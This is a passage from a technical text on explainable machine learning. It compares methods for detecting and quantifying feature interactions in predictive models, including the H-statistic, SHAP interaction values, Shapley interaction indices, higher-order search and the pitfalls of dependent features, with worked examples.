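Two-dimensional ALE plots leave out the main effects. The method divides the ranges of both features into a grid of cells. For each observation in a cell, it computes the effect of moving $x_j$ across the cell with $x_k$ at the cell's upper edge, and subtracts the effect of the same move with $x_k$ at the lower edge. It averages these differences within each cell, adds up the averages across the grid, and removes any main effects that remain. In the example, only cells that contain $x_3 = 0$ contribute. If such a cell runs from 0.2 to 0.3 in $x_2$, the effect of $x_2$ is 0.6 at the upper edge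 of $x_3$ and −0.6 at the lower edge, so the difference is 1.2. A flat ALE surface therefore means that the two features do not interact, but each may still have a large main effect.

Twenty features form 190 pairs, which is too many surfaces to inspect by eye. Analysts therefore score every pair and plot only those with high scores.

### The H-statistic

The most widely used score is the H-statistic, which comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. If $x_j$ and $x_k$ do not interact, the model is a sum of two functions, one without $x_j$ and the other without $x_k$. Averaging over all the remaining features turns the first into a function of $x_k$ alone and the second into a function of $x_j$ alone. When every partial dependence function is centred to have mean zero, this gives

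$$\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_j,x_k) = \mathrm{PD}_j(x_j) + \mathrm{PD}_k(x_k).$$

The statistic measures how far the model departs from this equation, as a fraction of the variance of the joint partial dependence:

$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \left[\mathrm{PD}_{jk}\big(x^{(i)}_j,x^{(i)}_k\big) - \mathrm{PD}_j\big(x^{(i)}_j\big) - \mathrm{PD}_k\big(x^{(i)}_k\big)\right]^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_{jk}\big(x^{(i)}_j,x^{(i)}_k\big)^2}.$$

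With independent features, the numerator corresponds to the variance of the interaction term $f_{jk}$, and the denominator corresponds to that variance plus the variances of the two main effects. In the example, $H^2 = 12/(0+0+12) = 1$ for $x_2$ and $x_3$, and $H^2 = 0/(3+0+0) = 0$ for $x_1$ paired with either $x_2$ or $x_3$.

The one-against-all version tests whether a feature interacts with anything. It compares the centred prediction with the sum of the feature's own partial dependence and the joint partial dependence on all the other features:

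$$H^2_j = \frac{\sum_i \left[f\big(x^{(i)}\big) - \mathrm{PD}_j\big(x^{(i)}_j\big) - \mathrm{PD}_{-j}\big(x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)\right]^2}{\sum_i f\big(x^{(i)}\big)^2}.$$

For $x_2$, the curve $\mathrm{PD}_2$ is zero and $\mathrm{PD}_{-2}$ is $3x_1$. The remainder is $\pm 6x_2$, with variance 12, and the predictions have variance 15, so $H^2_2 = 0.8$. The score for $x_3$ is also 0.8 and the score for $x_1$ is zero. Friedman and Popescu recommend computing this version first, and only for features that matter to the predictions. The pairwise version can then be used to find which features interact with the high-scoring ones.

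Some software reports $H$ and some reports $H^2$. An $H$ of 0.5 is an $H^2$ of 0.25, which means that the interaction accounts for a quarter of the variance of the joint partial dependence. Both values can exceed 1, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* notes, because main effects and interactions may partly cancel in dependent or small samples and leave a small denominator.

The main computational burden is prediction, since computing $\mathrm{PD}_{jk}$ at every observation takes $n^2$ predictions for each pair, or 190 million in total for 20 features and 1,000 observations. Analysts therefore use a random sample, often a very small one. Inglis and colleagues used 30 observations for a boosting model with 14 features, which took about 16 seconds on a laptop, and 20 observations for a random forest with 17 features, which took 79 seconds. Small samples make the scores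 unstable, but if no term of the model involves both features, the numerator is exactly zero for a sample of any size.

### Why a negligible pair can get the top score

Suppose the three-feature example has two more features of the same kind, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and the model adds $0.01\,x_4x_5$ to its prediction. This term never changes a prediction by more than 0.01, while the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$ changes it by up to 6. Neither new feature has a main effect, so their joint partial dependence consists entirely of the interaction, and $H^2 = 1$. Both pairs therefore get the top score, although the new pair contributes less than a millionth of the variance of the predictions.

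When Friedman and Popescu introduced the statistic, they warned that an interaction can be statistically significant without having much influence, and proposed replacing the pairwise denominator with the variance of all the predictions. In the example, this gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ a score of $12/15 = 0.8$, and $x_4$ and $x_5$ a score of 0.0000007. *Function Trees* (2024) uses the square root of this ratio, which is 0.89 for the first pair and 0.0009 for the second.

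Inglis and colleagues drop the denominator and take the square root of the average numerator. This unnormalised version has the same units as the prediction, and it gives 3.46 for $x_2$ and $x_3$ and 0.0033 for $x_4$ and $x_5$. It is easy to interpret when readers know the scale of the outcome. Dividing by the spread of the predictions works better for comparing models with different outcomes.

The problem also occurs with trained models. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, trained a boosting model on noisy data from the ten-feature function that Scholbeck and colleagues used to test the NLM. The function's only interaction is the term $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)$, and $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ have no effect. The H-statistic was nevertheless highest for the pairs $(x_8, x_9)$ and $(x_7, x_{10})$. The sizeable main effects of $x_1$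 and $x_2$ lowered the real pair's score by enlarging the denominator.

Inglis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random forest trained on 1,000 observations. The normalised version did find the real pair this time, along with numerous strong interactions among the irrelevant features. Most of these disappeared in the unnormalised version. (Correlated features can still cause false alarms with either version.)

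Inglis and colleagues call these interactions spurious, which is right about the data. The high scores still describe the model correctly, since the numerator would be zero if the model had not picked up a little interaction from the noise. The normalised version is still useful for deciding how to present two features known to matter. When $H^2$ is near 1, their separate curves show almost nothing about their joint effect, so a reader needs the surface.

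### Other ways to score a pair

Greenwell and colleagues propose a measure based on how much the importance of one feature varies with the value of the other. They fix $x_k$ at one value, take the slice of the two-dimensional PDP along $x_j$, and compute the standard deviation of the partial dependence values in that slice. They repeat this for every value of $x_k$ and take the standard deviation of the results. Then they swap the two features and average the two numbers. The measure takes about as much computation as the H-statistic on a grid of the same size.

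This measure can miss an interaction that reverses a feature's effect without changing its size. In the three-feature example, every slice along $x_2$ has slope 6 or −6, and both slopes give the same standard deviation, 3.46. The importance of $x_2$ therefore does not vary with $x_3$, so this half of the measure is zero. Only the other half detects the interaction, because the jump in $x_3$ is larger when $x_2$ is far from zero. If $x_2$ could take only the values −1 and 1, both halves would be zero, even though the sign of each feature's effect would still depend on the other feature.

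SHAP interaction values divide a single prediction among pairs of features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, introduced them for tree-based models. For a pair $j,k$ and a set $S$ of other known features, let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when the features in $S$ are known. The joint contribution of the pair is

$$\nabla_{jk}(S) = v(S\cup\{j,k\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S\cup\{k\}) + v(S),$$

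and the interaction value is a weighted sum over all such sets:

$$\Phi_{jk} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{2\,(p-1)!}\,\nabla_{jk}(S).$$

At the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the joint contribution of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 3 whether or not $x_1$ is known. With three features, both weights are 1/4, so $\Phi_{23} = 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5$. The value $\Phi_{32}$ is the other half of the same interaction. All the values together form a matrix, with what remains of each feature's SHAP value on the diagonal:

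$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1.5\\ 0 & 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the matrix adds up to that feature's SHAP value. The matrix separates the main effect of $x_1$ from the interaction, which the three equal SHAP values do not.

For most models, software has to estimate SHAP values and SHAP interaction values by sampling, which is slow. For a kidney-disease data set of 10,745 hospital visits and 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time for precise SHAP values and more than three years for the interaction values. Their algorithm for tree-based models computes both exactly in polynomial time.

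Analysts can rank pairs over a whole data set by averaging the absolute interaction values. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, divide this average by the total for all pairs that involve the feature of interest, because they find the raw numbers hard to interpret. Like the H-statistic, the resulting share can be large even when the interaction is small. In the extended example, $x_5$ accounts for 100 per cent of the interactions of $x_4$, however small they are.

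Loss-based measures use the prediction error instead of the predictions. Inglis and colleagues mention one that shuffles two features first separately and then jointly. If the features do not interact, the rise in error from shuffling both should equal the sum of the two separate rises. In the three-feature example, shuffling $x_2$ or $x_3$ raises the mean squared error by 24 each. Shuffling both also raises it by 24, because it destroys the same term. This is 24 less than the sum of the separate rises, 48, so the two features interact. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, the joint rise is 30, the sum of 6 and 24. Each shuffle takes only $n$ predictions, so the method needs much less computation than the H-statistic, but it requires observed outcomes and several repetitions to reduce the noise.

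The loss-based score can disagree with all the other measures when the model has learned an interaction that does not exist. Shuffling then replaces one wrong contribution with another that is, on average, equally wrong, so the error on fresh test data hardly changes. The score is therefore close to zero, even though the interaction may alter many predictions. This makes the score suitable for checking whether an interaction helps the model predict, but not for describing what the model does.

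The table gives scores for five functions, assuming independent features and a model that matches the true function. Features are uniform on $[-1,1]$ except for $a$ and $b$, which are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The SHAP column adds both halves of the interaction before averaging. The last column is the gap between the separate and joint rises in error.

| Pair | $H^2$ | Unnormalised $H$ | Greenwell | SHAP | Loss-based |
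|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the example | 1 | 3.46 | 0.87 | 3 | 24 |
| $0.01\,x_4x_5$ | 1 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.00002 |
| $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| $0.1x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The last two functions have the same interaction and differ only in the main effect of $x_1$. Reducing that effect raises $H^2$, because the denominator shrinks, but it lowers the measure of Greenwell and colleagues. Their measure ignores the sign of the slope of $x_1$, so it treats slopes of −0.5 and 0.5 as equal. This makes no difference when the main effect is large, because the slope is positive for every value of $x_2$, but when the main effect is small, the slope changes sign and the measure misses part of the change. The other three scores stay the same.

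### How well the scores find known interactions

Researchers can check these scores only on simulated data, where they know which features interact. Friedman and Popescu generated 5,000 observations with 100 features, 92 of which had no effect. The outcome contained an interaction among $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, another between $x_4$ and $x_5$, and separate effects of $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_8$. The noise had half the standard deviation of the signal. They trained an ensemble of rules derived from decision trees and subtracted from each H-statistic its average over ten models trained on artificial data without interactions.

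The one-against-all scores were high for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, somewhat lower for $x_4$ and $x_5$, and negligible for the other features they examined. The pairwise scores matched $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$, and $x_4$ with $x_5$. This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. Friedman and Popescu examined only the ten most important features, which excluded nearly all the irrelevant features that cause problems for the normalised version. They also note that real data rarely have such a sharp division between strong interactions and none.

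Herbinger and colleagues compared their own method, REPID, with the H-statistic, the measure of Greenwell and colleagues, and a SHAP index. REPID scores a feature by how much splitting the data on it makes another feature's ICE curves more alike. They drew 1,000 observations of four features and repeated each experiment 30 times. In the first experiment, $x_2$ interacted equally with $x_1$ and $x_3$ but not with $x_4$, and on average all four methods got this right.

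They then reduced the coefficient of $x_1$ from 1 to 0.1 without changing any interaction. On average, the H-statistic now ranked $x_1$ above $x_3$, and the measure of Greenwell and colleagues ranked it below, as the last two rows of the table would suggest. The SHAP index and REPID still ranked the two equally. In another experiment with small main effects, $x_2$ interacted twice as strongly with $x_1$ as with $x_3$, but the H-statistic averaged close to 1 for both interactions.

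A harder test used 2,000 observations of ten features, in which $x_2$ interacted non-linearly with five of the others. REPID identified exactly these five, both for a generalised additive model with the correct interaction terms and for a boosting model. With the additive model, the H-statistic missed the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in most of the 30 repetitions. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the large main effect of $x_1$ may have masked this interaction.

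Their formula suggests a simpler explanation. The two features interact only through the term $2x_3$, which applies when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive. Since $x_3$ averages zero, this term averages out of the joint partial dependence of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true value of their H-statistic is zero whatever the size of the main effects. The unnormalised version would also miss the interaction, because it involves three features and a pairwise H-statistic detects only what remains after averaging over the third.

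These comparisons are small, and most come from people proposing a rival to the H-statistic. Greenwell and colleagues, for instance, base their case against it on a single boosting model. The evidence against ranking pairs by the normalised version is still convincing, because the failures follow from its formula. There is much less evidence for choosing among the alternatives. Herbinger and colleagues did not include the unnormalised version, which would have avoided the errors caused by changing main effects.

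### Why there is no accepted threshold

Analysts would like to know which score is high enough to make a one-feature curve misleading. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) says that it is unclear which values of the H-statistic count as high or low. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, gives a statistical reason. The distribution of the statistic is unknown, so there are no critical values like those for the F statistic in a regression. It recommends checking the scores against two-dimensional PDPs. (Comparing a score with those of models trained on interaction-free data, as Friedman and Popescu did, shows whether it could be due to chance, but not whether it is large enough to matter.)

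In practice, people choose a cutoff by looking at the scores. Inglis and colleagues trained a boosting model to predict cervical cancer from the records of 858 patients. After inspecting a histogram of the unnormalised scores, which were in log-odds, they set the cutoff at 0.08, which left eight pairs. The two-dimensional PDPs showed no visible interaction for two of these: the number of sexually transmitted diseases with the number of sexual partners, and age with one particular infection. A discrepancy of 0.08 in log-odds multiplies the odds by only about 1.08, which would be hard to see on a heat map. The scores also came from only 30 randomly chosen patients, so some of them may be inaccurate.

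A universal threshold for the normalised statistic makes little sense, since the same interaction can score 0.14 or 0.25 depending on a main effect. The unnormalised version is easier to judge because it approximates the typical error from adding two one-feature curves instead of reading the joint surface. For the bank that refuses applicants with a predicted default probability above 0.20, an interaction score of 0.001 on the probability scale will hardly ever matter, but a score of 0.03 could change the apparent decision for many applicants near the limit.

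Even a sensible cutoff for single pairs can miss a problem that many pairs cause together. With independent features, the variances of the interactions add up. If each of the 190 pairs among 20 features has an unnormalised score of 0.01, the bank would consider each pair harmless, but the combined typical error is $\sqrt{190} \times 0.01 \approx 0.14$. Analysts should also check the additive share, even when no single pair stands out.

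## Higher-order interactions and different kinds of interaction

Some interactions escape every pair score because they involve three or more features at once. Take a model that multiplies three independent random signs,

$$f(s_1,s_2,s_3) = s_1s_2s_3,$$

where each sign is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Flipping any one sign always moves the prediction from one extreme to the other. But if we fix $s_1$ and average over the other two signs, the result is zero, and if we fix both $s_1$ and $s_2$, the average over $s_3$ is still zero. All three PDPs and all three two-feature surfaces are flat.

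The pairwise H-statistic is zero divided by zero here, and its unnormalised version is zero. The one-against-all version, which tests whether a feature interacts with any others, is 1 for every feature. An analyst who checked only pairs could conclude that the model has no interactions and report three flat curves, when the model consists entirely of a three-way interaction.

In a real sample of 200 observations, each average typically differs from zero by about 0.07. The normalised pairwise statistic divides one of these small numbers by another, and for this model the ratio is usually above 1. The software therefore reports very strong interactions between features whose joint surface is nearly flat. The analyst might correctly attribute these scores to a tiny denominator and still miss the three-way interaction.

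ICE curves reveal the problem, since half of the curves for $s_1$ rise and half fall. But colouring the curves by $s_2$ or $s_3$ alone doesn't identify what $s_1$ interacts with, because both colour groups still contain rising and falling curves. Only colouring by the product $s_2 s_3$ separates them.

### Searching without scoring every subset

Twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets in all. *A computationally conscious search for interactions* notes that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with their order, which makes an exhaustive search infeasible. A common rule of thumb, the hierarchy principle, favours simple effects over complicated ones. The textbook section *Approaches when Complete Enumeration is Practically Impossible* uses it to recommend looking first at pairwise interactions when some variation remains unexplained. This is sensible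 if higher-order effects are rare, but in the three-sign model pairwise interactions explain none of the variation.

Giles Hooker's 2004 paper, *Discovering Additive Structure in Black Box Functions*, offers a search with a firmer basis. Hooker scores a set of features by how much of the function is lost if those features may not all appear together in any term. With independent features, the score of a set $U$ is the variance of its own term in the functional decomposition plus the variances of all the terms that contain it:

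$$C_U = \sum_{T \supseteq U} \mathrm{Var}(f_T).$$

Every term that counts towards the score of a triple also counts towards the scores of its three pairs, so the triple can't score higher than the lowest-scoring pair. If a pair scores zero, the search can skip every larger set that contains it.

Suppose 3 of the 20 features are the signs above and the other 17 act additively. The search scores all 190 pairs and finds three with a score of 1. Only one of the 1,140 triples has all its pairs among those three, and no set of four does. The search therefore needs 191 scores instead of more than a million.

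Pruning on the pairwise H-statistic would go wrong here, because that statistic measures only the pair's own term, which is zero. Hooker's score for $s_1$ and $s_2$ is 1 because it includes the three-way term. It is also cheap to estimate. For each pair, we can draw two random observations $x$ and $z$ and compute

$$f(x) - f(z_j, x_{-j}) - f(z_k, x_{-k}) + f(z_j, z_k, x_{-jk}).$$

The score is the average square of this quantity, divided by 4. Scoring all 190 pairs with 1,000 draws takes at most 760,000 predictions, compared with 190 million for the H-statistic on 1,000 observations.

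The saving disappears when many features interact. If every pair among ten features interacts, all 120 triples remain to be checked, and possibly all 1,013 subsets of two or more features. Fitted models also rarely give interaction scores of exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff, and the discarded terms may be large in total.

Screening individual features before scoring pairs also reduces computation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measures how differently each feature acts in the explained input and in random background observations, keeps the 12 features with the largest average difference, and scores only the 66 pairs among them. In a test with five interacting pairs among up to 200 features, the screen kept all ten interacting features every time. With 50 features, it cut the time for an explanation from 41 seconds to 4. The method found about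 71 per cent of the true pairs with or without the screen, so screening did not cause it to miss the rest.

*Meta-ANOVA* (2024) also screens out unnecessary interactions before converting a black-box model into a functional ANOVA model, so that the new model can include higher-order terms. SPEX and ProxySPEX search for a small number of strong interactions in language models, which can have thousands of inputs.

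### Dividing one prediction among groups of features

Shapley interaction indices describe interactions in a single prediction. As before, $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when the features in $S$ are known. The joint contribution of a group $U$, given that the features in $S$ are already known, is

$$\Delta_U(S) = \sum_{W \subseteq U} (-1)^{|U|-|W|}\, v(S \cup W).$$

For a pair, this is the expression $\nabla_{jk}(S)$ used for SHAP interaction values. The Shapley interaction index (SII), which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages it over all sets of other features:

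$$I(U) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-|U|)!}{(p-|U|+1)!}\,\Delta_U(S).$$

A single feature's index is its SHAP value, and a pair's index is the sum of its two SHAP interaction values. In the three-sign model at the input (1, 1, 1), the joint contribution of $s_1$ and $s_2$ is 0 if $s_3$ is unknown and 1 if it is known, so their index is 1/2. Each single sign has an index of 1/3, and the triple has an index of 1. The seven indices add up to 3.5, while the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.

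Three newer indices correct this, so that all values up to a chosen order $k$ add up to the difference between the prediction and the average:

- k-SII keeps the SII for groups of size $k$ and adjusts the values of the smaller groups.
- The Shapley-Taylor index gives each smaller group only what it contributes when nothing else is known, and divides the rest among the groups of size $k$.
- Faith-Shap chooses the values whose sums come closest to $v(S)$ across all sets of known features, in a weighted least-squares fit that is exact for the empty set and the full set.

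The table shows the order-2 values they return for the product of three signs and a product of four, when all the signs are 1.

| Index | Three signs: each sign | Three signs: each pair | Four signs: each sign | Four signs: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

All three indices give every pair a positive interaction, even though the models have no two-way terms. At order 2, there is no separate term for the higher-order effect, so it is assigned to the pairs. If we raise the order to 3 for the first model, the indices all assign 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else.

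The library *shapiq* computes all of these indices for any model, up to an order that the user chooses. An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every set of features. With 100 background observations, explaining one input takes 25,600 predictions for 8 features and about 105 million for 20 features. The library therefore includes approximation algorithms, along with TreeSHAP-IQ, an exact and much faster method for tree ensembles. Langbein and colleagues extended the approach to survival models in SurvSHAP-IQ, which computes a separate set of values for each point in time.

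### Raising the order until little is left

Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg showed in 2023 that Shapley values of order $n$ correspond to additive models with interactions of up to $n$ features. If a model has no interactions among more than $n$ features, its order-$n$ values recover its terms.

We can see this in the three-feature example at the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). At order 1, each feature gets its SHAP value of 1.5. At order 2, k-SII leaves 1.5 for $x_1$, gives 0 to $x_2$ and $x_3$ individually, and gives 3 to their pair, which matches the functional decomposition. Order 3 changes nothing. In the three-sign model, the value of each single sign is 1/3 at order 1, −1/6 at order 2, and 0 at order 3. If values still change when the order increases, that suggests the lower order was not enough.

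To check the order $k$, the analyst should rebuild the predictions from the terms of the functional decomposition up to that order and compute their fidelity score on new observations. Comparing the sum of the values with the prediction doesn't help, because the two are equal at every order by construction, as they are for ordinary SHAP values.

If we add three times the product of signs to the three-feature example, with all six features independent, the main effects contribute 3 to the variance, the interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$ contributes 12, and the product of the three signs contributes 9. One curve per feature reproduces 12.5 per cent of the variance, and adding all 15 two-feature surfaces raises this to 62.5 per cent. The remaining 37.5 per cent requires a third-order term.

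The analyst can find the missing term without computing the interactions for all 20 triples of the six features. The explanation residual, $f$ minus the terms found so far, is a function that the analyst can query. Replacing the value of $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ leaves the residual unchanged, while flipping any one of the three signs negates it. The missing term must therefore involve all three signs and no other features.

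Before raising the order, it is worth asking whether another output scale would remove the interactions. Ten risk factors that each double the hazard, for example, produce interactions of up to ten features in the hazard but none in its logarithm. According to *Interactions and computer experiments*, it is sometimes possible to remove interactions that come from product terms, but never those that come from a function with different formulas in different regions, such as the three-feature example. (No change of scale makes the product of signs additive either.)

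A complete explanation may also be too long to read. With 20 features, an explanation up to order 3 contains 1,350 numbers for one prediction. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, propose dividing the features into groups whose members interact significantly and reporting one contribution for each group. For the same input in the three-feature example, the explanation would be 1.5 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$ and $x_3$ together. This is accurate and easy to read, but it doesn't show how the features within a group affect one another.

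### Substitution and gating can look identical

Oh shows that a reader can't learn this from an interaction value either, even for two features. Suppose a bank's model uses past defaults and high debt. Each occurs in half of the applicants, independently of the other, and the model returns 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

In one version, the model refuses anyone who has at least one of the two problems. For an applicant with both, either problem alone would have led to refusal, so the features substitute for each other. The model refuses three quarters of all applicants and every applicant known to have either problem, so the joint contribution of the pair is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.75 = -0.25$.

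In the other version, the model refuses only people with both problems. For an applicant with a past default but low debt, the low debt stops the default from having any effect, which Oh calls gating. The model refuses a quarter of all applicants, half of those with a past default, and none of those with low debt. The joint contribution is again $0 - 0.5 - 0 + 0.25 = -0.25$. The interaction value is the same for both applicants, even though the first would gain nothing by fixing one problem and the second would be refused if their debt rose.

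To tell such cases apart, Oh compares the explained input with background observations and computes three average effects for each feature:

- The standalone effect is the change in the prediction when the feature's value from the explained input replaces the value in a background observation.
- The in-context effect is the difference between the original prediction and the prediction after the feature takes a background value.
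- The effect of the remaining features is the change from the background prediction when all the other features take their values from the explained input.

The in-context effect minus the standalone effect is the interaction. For the past default, the numbers are:

| Model and applicant | Standalone | In context | Remaining features | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem is enough; applicant has both | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
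| Both problems needed; applicant has only the default | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Only the third column differs. In the first case, the applicant's debt raises the prediction by as much as the default alone would have, but in the second it lowers the prediction.

Oh uses these effects to give each feature one of six labels. A feature is inactive if its standalone and in-context effects are both negligible, and standalone if the two are nearly equal. It is reversed if they point in opposite directions, and amplified if the in-context effect is larger. If the in-context effect is smaller, the feature is redundant when the remaining features reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and gated otherwise. By default, an effect is negligible if it is below a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output.

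In the three-feature example at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), these rules label $x_1$ standalone and $x_2$ and $x_3$ amplified, although all three have the same SHAP value. In the three-sign model, every sign is amplified at every input.

### How accurate the labels are

To test the labels, Oh trained random forests, gradient boosting models and neural networks on noisy data from simple functions whose formulas determine the correct label for $x_1$. For example, in $2x_1 - 3x_1x_2$ with both features uniform between 0 and 1, the average slope of $x_1$ is 0.5, but the slope is negative when $x_2$ is above 0.8, so the correct label there is reversed. Oh tested 15 inputs from each situation and repeated the training three times.

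| Method | Amplified | Reversed | Standalone | Gated | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's labels | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| k-SII values alone | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| k-SII plus the sign of the other features' total | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The zeros exaggerate the difference. Interaction values cannot distinguish gated from redundant, so Oh's rule for them scores zero on both, whereas guessing between the two would be right about half the time. An accuracy of about 0.75 is still clearly better than guessing. The last row is more informative because it shows that Shapley values contain the missing information once the contributions of all the other features are added up. Oh acknowledges this and presents the labels, rather than the method of computing them, as the main contribution.

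The methods that could recognise gating did so with accuracies of only 0.73 to 0.81, even when they were given the partner feature. This suggests that part of the error comes from the fitted models or the thresholds.

Oh also reports that the labels "agreed with the generating logic in 95% of cases". This is the rate of agreement between labels computed on fitted models and labels that the same rules assign to the true function, so it measures how well fitting a model preserves the labels, not whether the rules are right. Agreement fell to between 60 and 70% when the cutoff for negligible effects was a hundredth of a standard deviation instead of a tenth.

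Oh's method was slightly worse than the dedicated indices at the separate task of finding which pairs interact. The test used eight features and seven functions with known interactions, including a product of three features. Precision was the share of true pairs among the n top-ranked pairs, where n is the number of true pairs. Oh's method and k-SII were both almost perfect on the true functions. On fitted models, Oh's pair score had a precision of 0.86 to 0.91 for individual predictions, against 0.94 to 0.95 for k-SII. After averaging over inputs, both ranked the true pairs first in every case. The normalised H-statistic also ranked them first for random forests, but its precision was only 0.54 for gradient boosting and 0.15 for neural networks, which adds to the evidence against using it to rank pairs.

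Real data have no correct labels to check against, so Oh asked how often the labels add information to SHAP values. In random forests trained on four data sets, between 45 and 57 per cent of pairs of feature contributions with nearly the same SHAP value had different labels. These figures cover only features with a relevant effect and a reliable label, about a quarter of the total.

In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking has a large standalone effect on the predicted charge. Its interaction with body-mass index added about $7,200 on average for seven smokers with an index of 30 or more, and subtracted about $8,800 for smokers with a lower index. Someone explaining a smoker's predicted charge would want to know which adjustment applies.

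The method takes 1.4 to 15 times as long as a standard sampling version of SHAP, which limits it to selected predictions. Its labels combine interactions of all orders, so "amplified" may refer to one partner or to several acting together. Nobody has tested whether the labels help people.

### Three numbers instead of one

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that no single score per pair can describe how features work together. Their main example is a model that returns 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the three-sign model with a different coding and half the range. They prove that some indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair a score of zero, which misses the interaction. They also prove that others, such as SII, give every pair 1/4 or −1/4, which wrongly attributes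 the three-way interaction to pairs.

The result for the first group holds only if the indices are computed up to order 3. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/6 or −1/6, and Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4. At order 3, the pairs get zero, but the same calculation assigns the full effect to the triple. The theorem therefore shows that reporting only pairs is inadequate, but it is not an argument against higher-order indices. Aghilar and colleagues also say that it is not a general impossibility result.

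Their alternative gives each feature three scores, based on how much the model's squared error for an input falls when the feature's value becomes known. This reduction can depend on which other features are already known. Uniqueness is the smallest reduction. Redundancy is the reduction when no other feature is known minus the smallest reduction. Synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction when no other feature is known. In the example with three binary inputs, knowing one input reduces the error by 1/2 if the other two are already known, and otherwise not at all. Each input therefore has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2.

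The bank's two cases also differ in these numbers. For the applicant with both problems, the past default has a redundancy of 0.25 and no uniqueness or synergy. For the applicant with only the default, its uniqueness is −0.25 and its synergy is 0.25, because knowing only about the default makes the prediction worse. Oh's label is clearer, since a reader may not recognise that "synergy" describes a feature that another one has switched off.

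Aghilar and colleagues tested their method on neural networks trained on data from the odd-number rule. They report that it recovered up to 411 times as much of the interaction as SII and related indices. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem, which implies a factor of only two for SII (1/2 against 1/4). Averaging over inputs may explain the discrepancy, since positive and negative values would cancel. On another synthetic data set, their estimates of uniqueness and pairwise synergy had correlations of 0.98 and 0.91 with the features' true roles.

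Like permutation importance, the method needs observed outcomes, and the computation it requires doubles with each added feature unless it samples the sets. Its three numbers per feature also don't show how many features are involved in an interaction, or which ones. In a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, each input has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2, the same as in the three-input model. An analyst who needs this information still has to score groups of features.

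## How dependent features and limited data mislead the checks

Most of the checks so far change one feature while keeping the others fixed, so they query the model at inputs that nobody observed. These inputs are plausible if the features are independent, but if the features depend on one another, many of the inputs are combinations that never occur, and the model has to extrapolate. As Molnar and colleagues point out, averages such as PDPs give these predictions the same weight as predictions for realistic inputs. A check can then report an interaction that doesn't affect any real case.

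### Interactions that exist only where there are no data

Suppose a model predicts bicycle hire from the temperature $x_1$ and the felt temperature $x_2$, both rescaled to be uniform on $[-1, 1]$. The two are practically equal in every observation. The prediction function is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The squared term is practically zero for every observation, so on real data the model is additive and linear. The term matters only for days that are hot but feel freezing, or the reverse, and the data contain no such days.

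To compute the PDP of $x_1$, we fix $x_1$ at $v$ and average over the observed felt temperatures, which gives $v + v^2 + 1/3$. The slope, $1 + 2v$, rises from −1 at the cold end to 3 at the hot end. A reader would conclude that hire falls as very cold days get milder, although the model never predicts this for a real change in the weather. If the values of $v$ come from the data, the two temperatures differ by more than 0.2 in 81 per cent of the evaluations behind this curve, but in none of the observations.

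The interaction checks raise false alarms too. The model is exactly additive on the data, but its ICE curves are not parallel, because the curve for a day with felt temperature $x_2$ has slope $1 + 2(v - x_2)$. The H-statistic $H^2$ is 0.27, so the summed PDPs reproduce only 73 per cent of the model's variance. At the input (0.5, 0.5), where the model predicts 1, the two SHAP interaction values add up to −1.17.

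Each curve in the ICE plot has a slope of 1 at the point where it passes through its own observation. Marking that point on every curve lets the analyst see whether the curves differ near the data or only far from them. Test error cannot show this, because removing the squared term would not change the model's prediction for any observation.

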